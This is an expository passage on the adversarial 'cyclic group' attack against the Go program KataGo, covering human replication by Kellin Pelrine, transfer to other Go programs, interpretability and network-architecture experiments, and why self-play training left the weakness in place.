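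More search could lower the adversary's win rate without improving KataGo's judgment of rings, because the adversary predicts KataGo's moves less accurately when KataGo searches more, and KataGo might also build fewer rings. Pelrine therefore picked ten positions, each KataGo's last chance to win a game that it had lost with 1,600 visits, and the team had KataGo search them for longer. It preferred a correct move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000, seven with 250,000 and eight with 500,000. This is fairly direct evidence that search helps, although ten positions is a small sample and all of them came from games against the earlier version of the adversary.

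The final version's traps held up much better against extra search. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games this version had won against KataGo with a million visits, and gave KataGo a billion visits in each. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five. Because the positions came from games KataGo had already lost, this is weak evidence of how often it would fail with a billion visits in a whole game. But a billion visits is about 100 times as many as programs use in typical computer tournaments, and Wang and colleagues concluded that search alone is unlikely to fix the problem without revolutionary progress in hardware.

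### A person learns the trick

People can use the attack because it does not depend on a precise sequence of moves that only a computer could find. Pelrine studied the adversary's game records, worked out the strategy, and used it himself. According to *Human games*, a page with records of his games, he played without a computer's help.

His version has the same parts as the adversary's. He sets up a small group and lures the program into surrounding it with a ring of stones. He then surrounds that ring and makes sure he can capture it before the program defends. Throughout, he has to keep enough territory elsewhere for the capture to win the game. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online explainer of the attack, advises that the outer encirclement can be loose as long as the ring cannot break out, and that the attacker should start filling the ring's liberties even if a count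 suggests that the race is lost. The program will often play elsewhere, making the slack moves that Go programs make when they are far ahead.

Pelrine mainly tested the attack on KGS, an online Go server, under the normal conditions for human players. He played JBXKata005, a custom version of KataGo run by someone unconnected with the team. It was ranked 9 dan and was the strongest bot available on the server at the time. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. In the other game he captured the ring as planned, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

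He then gave the bot a head start of three, five and finally nine stones, and won each time. The nine-stone game was harder to set up because the bot's extra stones surrounded his inside group from the beginning. By move 141 he had closed a ring of his own around the bot's stones, but the ring had many defects. The bot could easily have made two eyes inside it or captured important stones, but it did neither, and it resigned once he had captured the stones he had surrounded.

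Wang and colleagues say that a human professional with a nine-stone head start would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or computer. In normal play, humans need a head start against KataGo. Shin Jin-seo received two stones in his 2026 match against it, and 경향신문's *[여적]신공지능*, a South Korean newspaper column about that match, reports that few players could hold out against KataGo in practice games even with three.

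The KGS games show that Pelrine could repeat the attack reliably against one strong bot. At a clearly superhuman setting, 100,000 visits per move, he has one published win against KataGo. He also beat Leela Zero, another strong program, at that setting with the same method. In the KataGo game, KataGo was running a newer network that David Wu had trained for a tournament, which should have been at least as strong as the 2022 network. Pelrine had his inside group in place by move 36. By move 95 he had arranged the position so that KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in its ring, so completing the ring was not the mistake. By move 122 he had surrounded the ring. KataGo could still have defended, but by move 210 it had lost all its stones in that part of the board and resigned.

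The Financial Times broke the story in February 2023, describing Pelrine as an American player one level below the top amateur ranking. Some later accounts by other outlets need correcting. Vice's *a human amateur beat a top go playing ai using a simple trick* reported that he won by using suggestions from another computer program, but he used those suggestions to prepare, not during the games. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board game ever* said he played the 15 games against KataGo, without mentioning that his opponent was a custom version on a public server. Mezha.Media, a Ukrainian technology site, relayed Pelrine's view that the trick was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn.

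"Amateur" also understates Pelrine's skill. He is about 6 dan, which the online explainer compares to an international master in chess, and its author warns most readers that they probably could not beat KataGo this way. The attacker must still keep the outer stones connected, judge which of the program's threats need an answer, and count the score, but doesn't need to be anywhere near KataGo's level, or even a professional's. Wang and colleagues report that people outside the team have since reproduced the attack against KataGo. In the discussion under the explainer, a team member points to a player on the Chinese video site Bilibili who appears to have done so while giving KataGo a nine-stone handicap.

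It is debatable whether this counts as people beating KataGo. One reader of the explainer objected that humans had only carried out a strategy that a KataGo-style program had found using a great deal of computation. The explainer's author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and that a win still counts when the winning idea came from a machine or a friend. Both points seem right, because using a weakness is different from finding it. Pelrine won his games by his own play, so people can use the weakness. But strong players had used and studied KataGo for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before their program did.

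### Ke Jie on feigning incompetence

By August 2026, Ke Jie, one of AlphaGo's best-known opponents, had heard a version of the idea. He said in a livestream that people could now more or less beat the strongest programs by pretending to be stupid. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), an item uploaded by a user of the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports his explanation. According to him, researchers had set very weak programs against strong ones, then found that humans could do the same by playing chaotic moves that the program follows until it is worn down, even when the program starts with nine stones. He thought he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about this flaw at the time.

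Ke made this comment on a livestream, and the item describes no games in which he tried the method. His claim about AlphaGo is a guess. The details about the nine stones and the weak programs match the published results, but chaotic play alone is not enough, because the moves that look incompetent have to end with a ring that KataGo fails to defend. Wang and colleagues also tried their hand-written strategies against the patched 2022 network. None worked well, even when KataGo used no search, although mirroring the opponent's moves won very occasionally.

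### Novices beat the adversary

The cyclic adversary is weak at ordinary Go. Tony Wang, a Go novice and one of the paper's two lead authors, played two games against the final version with its usual 600 visits, and won by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. He had beaten the earlier pass adversary by more than 250 points in each of two games, so the cyclic adversary was the better of the two at ordinary Go.

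The team then put it on the Go server KGS under the name Adversary 0 and let the public play it for a month. Over more than 2,300 games, it earned a rank of around 17 kyu. Kyu ranks are the lower amateur grades, and a smaller number means a stronger player. GnuGo, an open-source program far weaker than KataGo, ranks between 10 and 11 kyu on the same server.

The cyclic adversary wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. A rating based only on those games would be nearly 5,750, about 1,900 points above the best human player of the time, which is even more absurd than the pass adversary's rating on the same basis. Yet a beginner can beat the cyclic adversary, so this attack shows the same non-transitivity as the pass attack, this time with KataGo at full strength.

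The comparison with humans was not quite even, because the adversary still predicted their replies with the 2022 network without search, which is a poor imitation of a beginner. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, because the attack often fails even against other KataGo networks. The version that beat the 2022 network also did well against checkpoint 127, an older network, but poorly against checkpoint 39, which is older and weaker still.

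Checkpoint 39 does not seem to have been any better at recognizing the danger. When the adversary's win rate against it began to fall during training, the team looked through the games and found that checkpoint 39 made many defensive moves when it was far ahead, including unnecessary ones. Some of these defensive moves happened to save the group that the adversary was about to capture. Human beginners often play like this too, because they cannot tell which of their groups need defending.

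## Do other Go programs share the flaw, and is network design to blame?

The original cyclic adversary often fails against older KataGo networks, so it might be exploiting a quirk of one network. To check, Wang and colleagues ran it against two strong programs by other teams, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without training it further. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%).

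Both programs searched deeply. ELF OpenGo used 80,000 visits per move, as in its games against professionals, and Leela Zero used up to 40,000. At these settings, each won most of its games against the 2022 KataGo network with 128 visits, the number at which that network is estimated to become superhuman. The adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, so both programs kept making moves it had not planned for.

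### Why a few wins matter

The adversary won 3.5% of its games, or about one in 28, even though it ranks around 17 kyu, below GnuGo. By the ratings that Wang and colleagues collected, GnuGo is about 2,100 Elo points weaker than the private AlphaZero copy that Timbers and colleagues attacked, so GnuGo should win about one game in 180,000 against that copy. ELF OpenGo with 80,000 visits is probably stronger than the copy. Elo predictions are unreliable across such a large gap, but ordinary skill can't explain the adversary's win rate. It won these games by capturing rings, just as it does against KataGo.

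David Wu gave test positions with cyclic groups to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, and looked at their policy and value outputs. All three misjudged the rings as badly as KataGo did, so the adversary's low win rates against the first two don't mean that they judge rings better. Wu thought some programs might happen to prefer moves that make a ring harder to build, but that the main reason for the low win rates was probably that the adversary had trained only against KataGo.

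People have had more success, because they can adapt to a new opponent. In his win over Leela Zero, Pelrine had his inside group ready by move 61. Around move 97 he could have connected his stones safely, but he chose to try to surround Leela Zero's ring instead. He had surrounded it by move 156. Leela Zero could still have survived by capturing one of the surrounding groups, but it didn't, and it resigned after losing the ring.

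Wang and colleagues report that other people have used the attack to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, a program from the Chinese company Tencent. Tseng and colleagues add Golaxy, another Chinese program. Neither paper gives the number of games people played or lost against these programs, so we can't calculate a success rate. The earliest evidence for Golaxy was a video in which it misjudged prepared positions with rings, which is weaker evidence than a win from an empty board.

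FineArt and Golaxy are closed programs, so an attacker can't run their networks at home. But an attacker can practice on KataGo and then use the same plan against them.

### Why agreement between programs is weak evidence

Players often check one program's judgment against another's. How much this helps depends on whether the programs make the same mistakes. If $A$ and $B$ stand for two programs misjudging a position, then

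$$P(A\text{ and }B)=P(A)\,P(B\mid A).$$

Suppose two programs each misjudge one position in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about only one position in a million. But if half of each program's errors involve rings that fool both, both are wrong about at least one position in 2,000, or 500 times as often. Checking one program's judgment against the other's therefore helps very little in positions with a ring.

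The same problem affects results between programs. KataGo's superhuman rating rests partly on its games against ELF OpenGo and on many games between KataGo networks. When both players think a ring is safe, neither is likely to try to capture it, so thousands of such games may never reveal the flaw. An amateur who counts the ring's liberties is a better check of whether it is safe than another superhuman program is.

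Besides rings, Go programs have had trouble with ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board and the outcome can depend on a stone on the far side. Many misread ladders even with thousands of visits per move. KataGo handles this with a hand-made input for chasing sequences, but developers can add such a fix only once they know about the weakness.

The teams trained their programs separately, so the flaw probably comes from something the programs have in common. Tseng and colleagues name two possible causes: the convolutional networks that all of the open programs use, and AlphaZero-style self-play training. They assume that FineArt and Golaxy, whose makers haven't published the code, have a similar design.

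### Losing count on a ring

A convolutional network processes the board in layers. At each point, a layer combines the numbers that the previous layer produced at that point and its neighbors, using the same weights everywhere. Information therefore spreads outward a little with each layer. Some layers in KataGo's network also summarize the whole board, but to judge a long chain of stones, the network may still have to pass information along the chain.

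Wu suggested that this causes the error. In his view, the network learns a local procedure for judging whether a group lives, and the procedure fails on rings because it has no way to detect that it has returned to a point it already counted. For example, a procedure might keep a running total of the liberties of each stone along a chain. On a chain with two ends, the total stops at the far end, and a group with 4 liberties gets a count of 4. A ring has no end, so after three laps the same 4 liberties count as 12, and a group in serious danger looks safe.

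Wu also thought it was natural for a convolutional network to learn a faulty procedure first and then get stuck with it. Rings are rare in normal play, so a procedure that fails only on rings would almost always give the right answer in training.

The hypothesis would explain why KataGo is so confident about rings that are about to die. But KataGo receives liberty counts as input, so the error can't simply be a failure to count liberties on the current board. It would have to arise later, when the network predicts how a fight will end. The hypothesis is plausible, but nobody has found such a counting procedure inside the network.

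### Looking inside KataGo

Wang and colleagues looked for traces of the error by taking positions with a ring of stones and changing them as little as possible to break the ring. In a position they built by hand, they swapped the colors of two neighboring stones. In another, from a real game, they changed the color of one stone. These changes did not affect any group's liberties or prospects, or the best next moves, and they changed the score by at most one point. Yet many KataGo networks evaluated the two versions very differently. This is strong evidence that the closed ring itself triggers the error, because little else had changed.

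The researchers then compared the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its outputs. Each layer of the 2022 network has 256 channels, each a grid with one number for every point on the board. At layer 26 of about 40, two or three channels differed sharply across the whole board between the ring and the broken ring. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared the 2022 network with a later one that had trained on ring positions. As a control, they made a similar small change to a position where the ring was already broken, and saw nothing unusual in these channels.

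The channels seem to respond at least partly to the ring itself, and not only to the network's estimate of who is winning. That estimate also changes when KataGo misjudges a ring, so it alone might have explained the differences in the channels. But in one pair of positions, the ring was safe and KataGo was ahead in both versions, and the channels still differed, though less strongly.

This does not show where the error starts. The network that had trained on rings began to diverge from the 2022 network after about layer 11, and the differences were especially clear around layers 21 and 22. Wang and colleagues therefore caution that the channels at layer 26 may not be the root cause. The study also compared only a few positions. The researchers did not alter the channels to see whether KataGo's judgment would improve, so the channels could be a symptom of the error rather than part of its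 cause. It is also unclear from the channels whether the network counts the same liberties repeatedly.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), a later study of the strong neural-network chess program Leela Chess Zero, shows what the missing experiment could look like. The researchers worked out which move the network favored at each intermediate layer. In some puzzles, it favored the right move partway through, sometimes an immediate checkmate, but finally chose another. The later layers increasingly favored safe play over attack. When the researchers changed its activations to counteract this preference, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles, which is causal evidence that the preference had been overriding the right answers.

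The chess result isn't direct evidence about rings, but it raises a possibility that Wu's hypothesis leaves out. KataGo's early layers might detect that a ring is in danger, and its later layers might discard the information. Researchers might be able to settle this by changing the network's activations, but not just by comparing them.

### A network without convolutions

To test whether convolutions are to blame, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program without them, using a vision transformer, a type of network first developed for images. A single transformer layer can combine information from any two points on the board, however far apart. Nobody had trained a professional-level Go program of this type before. The network had 16 layers and trained for 563 GPU-days on V100 processors. It learned only from games it played against itself, so it could not have picked up the flaw by imitating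 a convolutional program.

The transformer trained more slowly than a convolutional network and was weaker with the same computation per move. At 32,768 visits, its estimated rating was 3,877, about equal to the highest human rating on record. *Vision transformer*, a page on the team's website, calls this just short of superhuman. KataGo's December 2023 network reached a slightly higher rating with only 64 visits.

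The transformer also played three games against professionals at 65,536 visits. It beat Yilun Yang by 12 points and split two games with Ryan Li. It lost the first after getting into trouble in the Flying Dagger, an opening that KataGo had practiced and the transformer had not. Li agreed to avoid that opening in the rematch, and the transformer won by 4 points. So it shared at least one known weakness of earlier programs despite its different design.

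The transformer shared the ring weakness too. With no extra training, the original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, similar to its 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer at that setting with his own ring attack.

The retrained adversary has a distinct style. It tends to fill most of the board and place small groups inside the ring. In one sample game, it claimed the center at move 17 and had formed its inside group by move 49. The transformer surrounded this group, completing the ring at move 248. It captured the group soon afterwards, but the adversary set up a new one in the empty space. By move 283 the ring could no longer be saved, and the adversary captured it at move 335.

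The transformer misjudged rings even on small boards of 11 by 11 lines. This is evidence against the idea that it fails only when a ring is too large for whatever procedure it has learned.

### How much the transformer result proves

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness. Their experiment shows that a program can have the flaw without convolutions, but convolutions could still contribute to it in KataGo, since two networks can make the same mistake for different reasons. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of the team's work on defenses, had suspected convolutions and accepted that he seemed to be wrong. He added that the attack on the transformer looked distinctly different, so convolutions might still have been partly responsible for the original version. The unchanged adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer,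 which suggests at least some overlap between the two networks' weaknesses.

The result doesn't rule out Wu's broader idea either. A transformer can directly combine information from distant points, but it won't necessarily learn a correct rule for rings if a simpler one works in nearly all its training games. Before the experiment, Wu said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

Including its original training against KataGo, the retrained adversary used 2,632 GPU-days of compute, or 467% as much as the transformer's own training. The original adversary used only about 10% as much compute as the 2022 KataGo network, by the same team's estimates. The extra training against the transformer took about 410 GPU-days, or about 73% of the transformer's 563. The experiment therefore shows that the transformer has the flaw, but it doesn't show that someone starting from scratch could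 exploit it with little compute.

The transformer also received less than 3% as much training as KataGo's 2022 network. More training alone seems unlikely to fix the flaw, because it didn't fix KataGo's. But Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would be immune.

KataGo released a major transformer-based design in 2026, according to *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis. AI Sensei says that the strongest of these networks gives much better analysis at nearly the same speed, with fewer misreadings in complicated fights. But the company is describing its own service, and it gives no results for positions with rings. If the new networks are also much stronger than the 2024 transformer, they would allow a better test of whether the design matters.

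### Mixing the two designs

A hybrid network gives some reason to think that network design matters. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined convolutional and transformer blocks in a design called ResTNet. Tests on small boards suggested that the order of the blocks mattered. Networks made entirely of transformer blocks played worse than purely convolutional ones, and the best design repeated a pattern of two convolutional blocks followed by one transformer block.

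For the full-sized board, a 10-block hybrid network and a 10-block convolutional network were trained on the same million games between strong human players. Both networks then played the original cyclic adversary from 24 positions in which a ring was already on the board, with 30 games from each position. The adversary's success rate was 70.44% against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the hybrid.

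The hybrid also evaluated the rings more accurately than the convolutional network, though still not reliably. Each network predicted who would own each point at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid. Predicting 0 everywhere, which favors neither player, would give an error of 1. So the convolutional network was often confidently wrong, while the hybrid's predictions were, on average, about as accurate as predicting 0 everywhere.

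The hybrid also did better on ladders. Ju and colleagues trained a small additional output to predict, from each network's internal features, whether a chased group would escape. Counting uncertain answers as wrong, this output was right 59% of the time with the convolutional network and 80% with the hybrid. This fits the idea that purely convolutional networks struggle with patterns that stretch across the board.

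The ring test has several limitations. The 720 games against each network started from only 24 positions, so they were not very varied. Because each game starts with a ring on the board, the test measures whether the network can rescue the ring, but not how often the adversary could build one in a full game. Both networks were also small, and Ju and colleagues compared them with early KataGo networks, which were much weaker than the 2022 version. Most importantly, they did not train a new adversary against the hybrid. The original adversary won 2.5% of its games against Tseng and colleagues' transformer, but a retrained version won 78%, even with the transformer searching far more. A 23.91% success rate for an adversary that never trained against the hybrid therefore doesn't show that the hybrid is safe.

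The convolutional network in this study failed on rings even though it had learned from human games. Self-play is still the main suspected cause in programs like KataGo, but the weakness can evidently arise without it, at least in a much weaker network. Rings are also rare in human games, so a network trained on those games gets little practice at judging rings.

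## Why did self-play not remove the flaw?

Wang and colleagues expected self-play to find the easy exploits and train them away. A theorem supports that expectation, but KataGo's training does not meet its conditions. Still, the 2022 network learned from 56.6 million games in which both sides were trying to win. If the capture of a ring of stones can decide a game, it seems that a player should have captured one at some point and the network should have learned from the loss.

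### Exploitability and the hopeful argument

Go is a zero-sum game, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. In a finite two-player game of this kind, each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain expected result whatever the opponent does. That guaranteed result is the value of the game, and a pair of such strategies is an equilibrium. White's 6.5 points of compensation rule out draws, so one color must win if both sides play perfectly. Nobody knows which color that is, but if the players take each color half the time, the value is a 50% win rate.

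Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of an equilibrium. Let $u(o,\pi)$ be the expected result of an opponent $o$ against the policy $\pi$, and let $v$ be the value of the game. Then

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=\max_{o}\,u(o,\pi)-v.$$

An equilibrium policy has an exploitability of zero. The original cyclic adversary won 97.3% of its games against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits. If the adversary played both colors equally often, the network's exploitability at that setting is at least 0.973 − 0.5, or about 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5.

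Like any result against a particular adversary, this is only a lower bound on vulnerability, and a failed attack is weak evidence of safety, especially if the attackers tried only a few settings. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), a general reinforcement learning paper, shows how much the settings can matter. The researchers trained six defended agents and attacked each with 432 versions of one learned attack. The most damaging 5% of versions for each agent had little overlap with those for the others. Someone who tuned the attack on one agent and reused it on another could easily conclude, wrongly, that the second was safe.

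In Go, exploitability also leaves out how hard a program's weaknesses are to find. A perfect player would presumably beat KataGo nearly every time with either color, so KataGo's exploitability was probably close to 0.5 all along. Wang and colleagues assumed that KataGo had weaknesses and asked how hard they were to find. Surprisingly, a program at beginner level could win almost as often as a perfect player would.

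Under ideal conditions, self-play would drive exploitability to zero. In fictitious play, a method George Brown published in 1951, each player repeatedly finds the best response to the average of the opponent's past play. In a two-player zero-sum game, these averages converge to an equilibrium. Wang and colleagues also mention an analogy with image classifiers, which become somewhat more robust when trained on inputs designed to fool them. Self-play looks like an automatic version of this training, because the opponent is always trying to win.

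### Where KataGo's training departs from the theorem

Fictitious play works because each player responds to the opponent's whole history, whereas the simplest form of self-play trains only against the latest version. Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors by this kind of self-play, starting with a version that always plays rock. The next version learns to play paper, the one after that scissors, and the third rock again. Each version always beats the one before it, but after three rounds the program is back where it started. Under fictitious play, its choices, averaged over all rounds, would settle at about a third each.

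The theorem also assumes that each round finds a true best response, but KataGo's search rarely examines moves that its policy output gives a low probability. Tseng and colleagues think this lack of exploration may have caused the ring weakness. A program whose only opponent is equally strong and reasons the same way may never try anything very different. It can then get stuck judging groups by a method that works well in its own games but fails on rings.

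The results of those games can even reinforce the error. Suppose Black has a ring that White could capture, but the network evaluates it as safe. The same network plays both sides, so White doesn't attack the ring and Black doesn't defend it. Black wins, and the value output is trained to score the position as a win for Black. To correct the error, White would have to complete an attack that looks pointless until nearly the end. If the attack needed six moves, each of which the policy would choose one time in 100, White would complete it by chance about once in a trillion attempts. The real odds are better, because some of the moves will be useful for other reasons, but tens of millions of games may still be too few.

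The theorem treats each position separately, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for all of them. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average error over the positions that came up. If a fraction $p$ of those positions contain rings that the network misjudges, the average is

$$(1-p)\,E_{\text{other}}+p\,E_{\text{ring}},$$

where $E_{\text{other}}$ and $E_{\text{ring}}$ are the average errors on the two kinds of position. If $p$ is one in a million and errors run from 0 to 1, getting every ring completely wrong adds at most a millionth to the average, so training has very little to gain from fixing the problem. An unexploitable policy, by contrast, needs a good reply in every position an opponent can force, including those that two strong players would never reach.

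### When beating the latest version is not progress

Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example of non-transitivity. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, analyzed what this does to self-play. They describe a game by a function $\phi(v,w)$, which is positive when player $v$ tends to beat player $w$ and changes sign when the two swap places. In a purely transitive game, every player has a rating $f$, and

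$$\phi(v,w)=f(v)-f(w).$$

Self-play depends on the assumption that a program that beats its latest version also beats all the earlier ones. In a purely cyclic game, each player's wins against some opponents are balanced by losses to others, so improving against one opponent means getting worse against another. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

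Researchers tested self-play against three other training methods on two games about dividing limited resources. In one, Colonel Blotto, each player spreads 10 coins over three areas, and the player with more coins in an area wins it. The final program from self-play did worse than the populations of programs from the other methods. But these games are highly cyclic, and players choose without seeing each other's choices. In Go, players take turns and nothing is hidden, so there is a perfect way to play, and a player who used it would never have a losing record against anyone. Cycles in Go can therefore involve only imperfect players.

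Balduzzi and colleagues also point out that a player who seems worse than everyone else may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. The cyclic adversary fits this description. KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, so anyone who saw only those results would expect the adversary to have no chance against KataGo.

Elo ratings make the same prediction. Suppose, with invented win rates, that a strong program S beats an amateur B in 99% of games, and B beats an adversary A in 99%. A win rate $w$ corresponds to a gap of $400\log_{10}\frac{w}{1-w}$ points, so each gap is about 798 points. S is then about 1,596 points above A, and the predicted chance that A beats S is

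$$\frac{1}{1+10^{1596/400}}\approx\frac{1}{9{,}800},$$

or about once in 10,000 games.

Now suppose that A beats S in 97% of games. A would have to be rated about 604 points above S, which is impossible if S is rated above B and B above A. The best-fitting ratings, which minimize the squared errors in the gaps with each pairing weighted equally, put S 65 points above B and B 65 points above A. They predict that S beats B 59% of the time, B beats A 59%, and S beats A 68%. The first two predictions are far too low, and the third has the wrong winner. In Balduzzi and colleagues' terms, these ratings are the transitive part of the results, and the remaining 733 points in each pairing are the much larger cyclic part.

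### Do cycles disappear as players improve?

Self-play has nevertheless produced excellent Go programs. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation. It compares the strategies in a game to a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the amount of non-transitivity at each skill level. The top is wide in the middle, where players have many styles that beat one another in cycles. It narrows toward the tip because very strong players win mostly through skill. If this is right, a program that starts fairly high up can keep improving without having to deal with many cycles.

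Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. In their construction, each player begins by placing stones on its own half of the board in an order that encodes its identity. Both players then look up the winner in a prearranged table, and the loser resigns. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including an enormous cycle. These strategies play terrible Go, so they belong in the wide middle of the spinning top.

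The proof doesn't show that cycles become rare near the tip, and the experimental evidence for Go comes from only a 3×3 board. For each game they studied, Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 players by varying the depth and random seed of standard search programs, some of which tried to lose. They sorted the players into clusters by repeatedly calculating an equilibrium and removing the players in it. In Go, the clusters were largest at medium strength and shrank toward the top, although the strongest players still needed some variety of style. None of these players had trained specifically to exploit another.

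Wang and colleagues took the hypothesis to imply that results involving a player as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive. Their own results contradict this, because the adversary beats KataGo, an amateur beats the adversary, and KataGo beats the amateur. How much this cycle counts against the hypothesis depends on its version. In the simplest version, players fall into layers, and everyone in a higher layer beats everyone in a lower one. All three players would then have to share a layer. Most strong human players would be in it too, since they lose to KataGo but beat the amateur, so belonging to that layer would indicate almost nothing about a player's skill.

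Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that real games don't divide so neatly. Their looser version ranks whole clusters of players, and a member of a weaker cluster can still beat a member of a stronger one, so a single exploit is compatible with it. KataGo may also be far below the tip, because a program can be better than every human and still be far from perfect. Czarnecki and colleagues also warn that learning algorithms can produce highly exploitable strategies, and they mention exploits that people found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2. The Go attack therefore refutes the idea that a superhuman rating makes large cycles unlikely, but it doesn't show that cycles are as common among strong players as among weak ones.

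### Strong play in games with known answers

Nobody can measure how far KataGo is from perfect play, but researchers can measure this for programs that play smaller games. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp and checked their moves with exact solvers. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. In Chomp, they take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. The player who takes the top left square loses.

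Some programs learned only from self-play, while others also received the solver's best moves during training. The researchers had each kind play 60 games against itself, spread over three training runs, and also tested it on positions reached by random moves.

| Game | Training | Games without a mistake | Optimal moves in full games | Optimal moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | self-play only | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 58.9% |
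| Connect Four | with solver's moves | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 76.8% |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | self-play only | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 50.0% |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | with solver's moves | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 100% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | self-play only | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | with solver's moves | 60 of 60 | 100% | 82.9% |

With self-play alone, the first move of every Chomp game on these rectangular boards was a mistake. On square boards, the program played the winning side perfectly in the sample games. There is a simple way to win on a square board. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the losing corner, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copies the opponent's moves on the other arm. The program seems to have learned this method through self-play, but it didn't learn the more complicated winning moves on rectangular boards.

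The solvers also found errors that self-play could reinforce. In the Connect Four games, the player to move won from 117 of the 814 positions (14.4%) that the solver judged lost, because the opponent missed the win. If a training game goes this way, the network learns to treat a lost position as a win. Self-play could have taught KataGo in the same way that a vulnerable ring is safe. The rates for Chomp were lower, at 3.1% and 4.3%, and adding the solver's moves did not always reduce them.

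The last row of the table is especially relevant to KataGo. With the solver's help, the program made no mistakes in 60 full games, yet it chose wrongly in 6 of 35 random positions. Kong and colleagues suggest that good play in full games left it unprepared for positions that such play may never reach. An opponent who steers the game into one of those positions could exploit this, although the study didn't train any adversaries.

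The Connect Four program trained on only 14,000 games per run and the Chomp programs on 7,000, compared with tens of millions for KataGo. Much longer training might have removed many of the mistakes. Kong and colleagues also report no matches against people, so the programs may not have been superhuman. The study is better evidence of how self-play can go wrong than of how often it does in a program like KataGo.

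### Earlier failures in Go

Go programmers already knew of gaps that self-play had left, including the trouble with ladders. In a ladder, both sides have only one sensible move at each step, so there are almost no branches to search, but the sequence can run for dozens of moves. Wang and colleagues list other gaps, based largely on discussions with David Wu. Programs have occasionally failed to notice that a very large group could be captured on the next move, in slightly unusual positions that an intermediate player would have judged correctly. Wu dealt with these problems in KataGo by hand, but Wang and colleagues learned of the ring weakness only after training the adversary.

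Wang and colleagues also built a position that is easy for people but hard for KataGo. Black has a row of separate groups and wins by connecting them all, which captures a large white group. Whenever White plays between two of the groups, Black connects those two, and otherwise Black connects any others. When KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the time. They suspect the position is hard for KataGo because Black must follow this rule without error over many moves.

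Wang and colleagues consider the ring weakness more serious than these failures, partly because attackers can exploit it consistently. Mirroring the opponent's moves, by contrast, wins only occasionally, because the opponent has most of the game to find, by chance, a good move that breaks the symmetry.

### Training against many opponents

If self-play fails because it trains against too few kinds of opponent, one remedy is to add more. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that Balduzzi and colleagues extended, keeps a population of programs. In each round, it measures how the programs do against one another, calculates an equilibrium mixture of them, trains a new program to beat that mixture, and adds it to the population. In rock-paper-scissors, a population that starts with only rock gains paper, and then scissors. The equilibrium mixture then uses each a third of the time, and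 no opponent can exploit it.

PSRO would not necessarily have found the ring attack. If the newest program beats all the others, the equilibrium consists of that program alone, and PSRO becomes equivalent to self-play. This is roughly the situation when each new KataGo network is stronger than the last. PSRO has an advantage over self-play only when a training run finds an opponent that wins in some other way. If the cyclic adversary joined the population, for example, new programs would have to play well against both it and KataGo. But Wang and colleagues trained that adversary from a random network. In the version of PSRO that Balduzzi and colleagues describe, each new program starts from an existing one, which in Go might just produce a slightly stronger KataGo.

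AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, addressed this by including exploiters, programs trained to find weaknesses in the others. That is much closer to what Wang and colleagues did to KataGo. But the approach takes a lot of computation, and it is hard to know how many opponents are enough. In Czarnecki and colleagues' simulations, training with a small population kept cycling through strategies, while training with a large enough one almost always reached the best strategies. For a real game, there is no simple way to calculate the necessary size without working through the whole game. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that in their own variant of PSRO, if every program has a different weakness, the population can fill up with specialists whose tricks work against only one opponent.

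Methods of finding weaknesses that use less compute would help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that, instead of training an opponent, searches for situations in which an agent does badly. For Go, someone would still have to check whether an opponent could bring about those situations in a real game.

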